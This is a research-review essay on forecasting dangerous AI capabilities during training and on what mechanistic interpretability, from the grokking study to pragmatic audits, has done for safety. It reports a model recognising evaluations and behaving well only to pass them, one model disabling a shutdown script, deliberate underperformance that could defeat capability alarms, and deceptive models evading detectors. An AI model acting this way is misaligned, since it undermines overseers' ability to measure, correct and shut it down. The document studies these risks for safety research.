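The example assumed a known precursor, but most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. Howe acknowledges this and says his benchmark can score the work of finding precursors but not replace it. If hacking at OpenAI's Critical level grows out of many ordinary skills, such as reading code, keeping track of a plan and recovering from errors, it may have no distinctive precursor. A developer would then do better to measure how reliably the model completes each step of an attack, which doesn't require access to the network's internals.

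A further difficulty is that the copying circuit forms during pre-training, while OpenAI's September guidelines concern reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed that a model can go from almost no successes to nearly complete success during reinforcement learning. Nobody has scored a precursor forecast in that setting.

A frontier developer also has only one run, which isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. It has no negative runs either, since nobody trains a frontier model that is designed to lack an ability. Howe proposes training other models in which the ability is deliberately blocked, as he did for copying. He considers a library of such runs the most useful thing developers could take from his work.

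In his procedure for a single named ability, the developer identifies the precursor, combines it with a graded test of the behaviour, and records both often. The developer trains a set of ordinary runs to measure the ratio between alarm and event, because Howe's 1.11 to 1.36 may not apply elsewhere, and a set of blocked runs to count false alarms. It then fixes the alarm rule and monitors the large run.

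This takes a manageable amount of compute if the runs are small. Showing a false-alarm rate below 5% requires 59 blocked runs. If each used a thousandth of the main run's compute, together they would add 5.9% to it. At a hundredth each, they would add 59%, which no developer is likely to accept for one ability.

Small models can miss rare abilities that larger ones acquire, as Huang and colleagues' experiments showed, so an alarm could stay quiet across a set of small runs only because those models never acquired the ability. The smaller runs OpenAI used while its largest one was on hold have the same limit as evidence of which abilities the large run will produce.

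Blocking a dangerous ability is also harder than blocking copying. Howe only had to remove repeated passages from an invented language. For hacking, a developer could remove texts about computer security, but the model would still learn a lot from ordinary code and might work out the rest. Removing all code would block hacking more reliably, but the resulting model would be so unlike the real one that the alarm not going off would prove little.

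The most valuable negative run would probably be one in which the model sees plenty of code and still can't hack. A precursor that is useful for ordinary programming would form in that model too and set off a false alarm. Howe found this problem with his trap language, in which the bare precursor failed in all ten blocked networks. He asks developers to include such a trap among their negative runs. It is unclear whether anyone can build a good one for hacking, because nobody knows how much hacking ability a model that is strong at programming has by default.

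Even a well-calibrated alarm can stop working when the training recipe changes. Howe's fixed delay failed after such changes, and he tested its replacement, a ratio, blind on only one new setting. His experiments changed just one or two things at a time, whereas frontier recipes change much faster. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that its pre-training loss improved steeply in 2026 and that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI also reported in August that it was changing its reward models, penalising more kinds of cheating, and applying alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, so calibration runs from the spring would have tested a different process.

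Howe proposes repeating the calibration after any change that could alter the pace of learning. That is sensible in a laboratory with one graphics card. But a company that changes its training recipe every few months would need to finish its 59 blocked runs and its set of ordinary runs between settling each recipe and starting the main run, when its computers are most in demand.

A model that recognises a test could also undermine the alarm. Howe's repaired version relies on a slight improvement in the behaviour itself, which a model could hide by deliberately underperforming. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to track whether models notice they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is less of a concern early in pre-training, when a model has no way to act on such knowledge, but it becomes serious in the later stages,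 where most of the dangerous abilities have appeared so far.

Compute is probably the smallest of these obstacles. OpenAI's 20% figure is for monitoring every token a model produces while it works. Measuring a precursor only requires running the model on a few test passages at each checkpoint, so it should take far less compute. Xu's commutator defect takes more than that because it requires extra training steps.

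### Forecasting from smaller models and rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024) forecast abilities without knowing the mechanism behind them. They start from the observation that fine-tuning on a task lets smaller models succeed at it. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 training examples before it can do a task, and a model twice as large needs only 100. Extending the trend suggests how large a model would have to be to do the task with a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

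Snell and his co-authors fitted curves of this kind to small models and tested them on four standard benchmarks where larger public models already showed the ability. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have it. That is much further ahead than Howe's rule, which extends at most 36% beyond the alarm. In the hypothetical run, it would be like forecasting day 200 from day 50. But the method predicts whether a model of a given size will have an ability, based on comparisons between separate models, so it doesn't give a day within a run. Because the predictions were correct only in some cases, they also give weak assurance to someone whose only concern is a missed capability.

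This gives a developer a forecast before the large run begins, which is a large practical advantage. The method needs examples to fine-tune on, and for hacking or biological weapons this means deliberately building a small model that is good at something dangerous. OpenAI's early policy already involved fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities to test them, so this would not be a new kind of risk, but the developer would have to guard the results carefully.

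*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different gap, between the number of requests that testers try and the much larger number that users will send. The method estimates the probability that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. From a small test, it could forecast harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to a thousand times as many requests.

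Their forecasts concern finished models, so they don't show when an ability will form, but estimating small success probabilities directly could still help during training. If a checkpoint completes an attack once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will show no success 99% of the time. If a later checkpoint succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the same test will still show no success about 90% of the time. The success rate has risen tenfold, and the test would probably miss it. Direct estimates of these probabilities would show the increase, and developers wouldn't need to understand the network to make them. Someone would first have to check that such probabilities rise steadily across checkpoints, and they might not for an ability that depends on a single discovery.

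### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

All of this assumes that the developer can tell when a model has gained an ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a network can have an ability for some time before ordinary prompts bring it out. They trained small image generators on coloured circles described by size and colour, leaving out one combination. At some point in training, a generator could produce the missing combination if the researchers altered its internal representation of the request or exaggerated the request beyond anything in the training data. Normal requests for that combination started to work only later.

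The hidden ability appeared at a consistent time across runs, which suggests that it is a real stage of training and not an accident of one network. But the experiments used toy images, and the researchers knew exactly which two properties the network had to combine. They hypothesize that the result extends to larger generative models. For a language model, the closest practical equivalent is to fine-tune a checkpoint briefly on the task, or give it better tools, and then test it again.

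The result affects how to interpret the dates in the day-50 example. If the developer defines the event as success with ordinary prompts, the range from day 55.5 to day 68 is an estimate of when the ability will become visible. A fine-tuned copy of the day-50 checkpoint might already succeed. If so, someone who stole the weights that day, or an employee who continued training them, would also have the ability, and pausing on day 51 would not prevent this.

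A cautious developer would therefore define the event as the point when the strongest practical elicitation first brings out the capability, and calibrate the alarm against that. The warning time would probably shrink, and it might vanish if the precursor formed at the same time as the hidden ability. Howe's copying test used ordinary sequences, so his ratio of 1.19 is between a precursor and a visible ability. A developer could use the same small runs to measure the separate ratio between a precursor and the point when fine-tuning can first bring out the ability, by fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint.

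## Judging grokking as a demonstration of interpretability for safety

People cite the addition network as proof that looking inside models can make AI safer, although no developer yet bases decisions on internal signs that precede a new capability. The study of that network belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Researchers in the field value the study more for how thoroughly it explained one network than for what it revealed about grokking.

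### Why the addition network became a showcase

In 2022, explanations of trained networks usually covered only a small part of the network. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team gives the example of a 2022 study that needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The study did not try to explain the layers of neurons between those heads.

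Nanda explained each stage of the addition network's computation, from input to answer, and could check each one separately. Besides the waves in the input numbers' embedding, he found that the neurons fell into clusters, one for each key frequency. For one neuron he examined closely, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 90% of the variation in its activity. When he overwrote the neurons' activity with formulas of this kind, the network's loss didn't change, so whatever the formulas left out wasn't helping it answer. The output scores also matched the rotation formula. An explanation that was wrong about the neurons might have passed the check on the input, but it would probably have failed when he overwrote them.

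Nanda also hadn't expected the network to use trigonometry and learned that it did only by studying its weights. This makes the finding more convincing, because researchers who look for a particular method can often find traces of it. The result interested people outside the field because it explained what the network was doing while its test scores stayed flat.

The account wasn't quite complete, though. Nanda didn't know why the neurons left out one of the six frequencies in the input stage. One extra cluster of neurons had no frequency and no clear purpose. He never worked out how the network stored its memorised answers. He also analysed the run only up to step 40,000. Around step 43,000, the network began to attend to the equals sign, its training loss fell a little and its held-out loss rose. Nanda guessed that a further circuit was forming, but his account of the algorithm doesn't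 explain or predict this change.

### What Nanda claimed for the work

Nanda and Lieberum's 2022 write-up discussed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In it, Nanda admitted that he had started the project because he got hooked on the puzzle while on holiday, and he called his argument for its relevance to alignment "post-hoc reasoning".

Besides his speculative worry about dangerous abilities arriving in phase changes, Nanda made an argument that doesn't depend on grokking happening in large models. Researchers usually predict what a network will learn by asking which solution has the lowest loss. That fails when two different mechanisms have similar losses, as memorising and adding did in his network. A deceptive model would have reason to produce the same outputs as an honest one during training, so the loss couldn't distinguish them either,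 and someone would have to look inside the model. The analogy is good, but Nanda could separate the two mechanisms in the addition network because he knew exactly what one of them looked like, and nobody has a comparable description of deception.

If researchers had a tool that detected deception, they could penalise a model during training whenever the tool detected it. Nanda expected this to fail badly, because training would tend to produce a model that still deceives but evades the tool. He suggested trying this risky idea first on the addition network, where it would be easy to test, with a measure like the excluded loss.

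When a commenter called the write-up some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, Nanda replied that he wouldn't put it in that group.

He later reviewed the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In his view, its main contribution was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible, by recovering a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considers the algorithm itself and the findings about grokking "much less interesting". He also credits luck, because he "semi-accidentally" picked a problem that other people already cared about and that was unusually easy to interpret.

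He thinks another large part of the paper's impact was drawing people into the field. It was cited more than 100 times in under a year, though he discounts many of those citations as routine references to the field's existence. Several later papers built on it, including the study of Clock and Pizza networks, and at least one researcher he mentored entered the field because of it. It is required reading in a university course run by the Bau Lab.

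Whether that growth helped safety depends partly on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Nanda finds it plausible that some of the effort now going into mechanistic interpretability should go to other kinds of alignment research. But he also says that people suit different kinds of work and that many newcomers arrive for reasons unrelated to alignment, so the field's growth doesn't simply take people away from other alignment research. Interpretability might also help companies build more capable models, but he guesses that good interpretability work is still strongly positive on balance. His evidence, mostly citations, online attention and anecdotes, shows that the paper was influential but not whether its influence made AI safer.

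### What one network can prove

The addition network shows that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network's weights, which a sceptic could have doubted before this work. It doesn't show how much harder this gets in larger networks, and Nanda warns that people underestimate the jump even to a one-layer language model. No one's decision about a model depended on the result, because nobody was going to deploy a network that adds modulo 113.

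Critics say the task was too clean, and Nanda largely agrees. Modular addition is periodic, so Fourier analysis suited it perfectly, and he says his specific techniques aren't much use on real models. He thinks there is little left to learn from this kind of work on toy algorithms.

Gao argues that studying small models teaches researchers how to understand larger ones. If they fully understood GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, they would know much more about how to make GPT-2 understandable. His team has also moved beyond arithmetic by training language models with few connections between their parts. It explained some of these models' behaviours with circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, and a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. But the team had to train the models from scratch to be legible, and Gao says that neurons picked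 at random from them are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

Human labour is a weaker objection than it was in 2022. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines in which one language model takes the texts that most strongly activate a part of a network and proposes a description of what that part detects. Another model uses the description to predict the part's activity on new text, and a close match supports the description. These pipelines can cover networks with billions of weights with very little human effort. But they label parts separately, whereas Nanda explained how the parts combined to give the right answer.

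The most damaging objection for forecasting is that Nanda explained grokking after watching it happen. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) have since developed a related theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. They used it to predict two new behaviours, which they then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised slips back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops at partial accuracy. These predictions cover what small networks will do, but not when a particular run will change.

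*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects more broadly that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Howe's copying alarm partly supports this, because he had to add an ordinary test of the model's behaviour to stop the false alarms. But the test wasn't reliable by itself either, so the precursor helped.

### Making training stages the subject

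Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, turned the study of how networks develop into a research programme. It came out of a meeting between alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the local learning coefficient. Their main examples were induction heads and a toy model of how networks pack many concepts into a few neurons, not grokking. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what a network knows arrives in phase transitions to organise the research around them, though they didn't think all of it does.

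*Developmental Interpretability*, a short description of the programme, states its safety goal as developing tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

One commenter thought the founders had understated their case, because transitions are where extrapolation fails and so are what a safety team most needs to detect. Supporters of the programme were more cautious in the same discussion, and didn't necessarily expect every dangerous capability to arrive in a transition. They expected to start with transitions that are large relative to the network, since smaller ones need more sensitive tools. How small a transition researchers could detect with reasonable compute was an open problem. The difficulty of detecting small transitions is a serious limit for frontier models, where a dangerous new ability might involve only a tiny share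 of the weights.

The programme has since produced good descriptions of small models. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* reports that the ability to learn from earlier text emerges in discrete stages, which researchers can find from the geometry of the loss without tailoring the method to the model or its data. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of individual parts of a network and followed its attention heads as they took on different roles. Unlike the original coefficient, these measurements can show where in the network a change is happening. But their model had only two layers, both made of attention heads.

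The programme hasn't yet produced an advance warning for a large model. Barez and colleagues describe its main goal as scientific explanation and assign forecasting to a related approach, interpretability across time. That fits poorly with the programme's stated aim of preventing dangerous capabilities. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the field has only 10 to 50 full-time staff, so the lack of a forecast after three years is only weak evidence that nobody can make one.

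The nearest things to an internal early warning in the survey by Barez and colleagues come from research on other stages of training, and they concern how a model will behave, not whether it will suddenly gain an ability. In work on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, internal features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. In another study, a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned it would be afterwards. Before fine-tuning begins, researchers can also compare the training data with an internal direction linked to a trait such as flattery, and flag the examples likely to instil it.

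*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* tracks individual features across saved checkpoints. Most began to form around the same point, and more complex ones came later. This finding is useful for knowing where to look, but it came from analyzing checkpoints that already existed.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team and gave up the goal of reverse engineering whole models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summed up his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda's team explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

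The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests on current models that stand in for problems with future ones. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many simpler parts. The team expected detectors built from those parts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It learned more from that test than from trying to make the tools reproduce the network's activity more accurately.

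The team no longer treats toy models as a good default for open-ended research, because their quirks may not generalise. Someone proposing the addition study today would therefore need a convincing reason to expect it to help with safety. The study would do better on another of the team's standards, that an explanation should correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene on the model.

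The team's own showcase is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the researchers suspected that it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to pass. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says that researchers should check for it.

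The audit corrected a safety measurement on a frontier model, which the addition study couldn't have done. The audit also required far less understanding of the network, as did another of the team's cases, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then complied every time, and the researchers never needed to examine the network's internals.

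The audit and the shutdown investigation each found a behaviour that a trained model already had, so neither was a warning in advance. Pragmatic teams could build a capability forecast, since their approach allows any method that works, but Google DeepMind's examples don't include one.

Other researchers objected to the change of direction. Gao wrote that the ambitious programme was not dead, and argued that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He conceded that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests, but saw this as room for improvement. A commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI system seemed "an unattainable goal", because these systems absorb too much of the world's detail for one person to hold. Gao's side hasn't given advance warning of a sudden capability gain in a large model either.

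Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post defended curiosity-driven research, saying that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The addition study modestly supports this view, since Nanda did it out of curiosity and it influenced a whole field. But it also shows why Google DeepMind wants a check on curiosity, because a satisfying explanation can attract a lot of follow-up work before anyone asks what it is for.

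### Claims that large models are already legible

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about large models than Nanda or Gao. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that researchers gave up too early on interpreting individual neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the leading explanation was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few. Cammarata now thinks that most of these mixtures have ordinary causes. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

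Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, suggest that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, so the gap doesn't measure how much more legible networks have become. He says his percentages depend on how weak a response he counts and on what he treats as a single job, and he presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

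If he is right, training runs would be easier to monitor. Researchers could read the same neurons at successive checkpoints without first training another model to untangle them, and might notice when one began to take on a new function. He hasn't claimed to have forecast a capability this way, and clear labels wouldn't be enough for a forecast. The previous-token head in Howe's experiments had about as clear a function as any part of a network can have, and it still caused false alarms.
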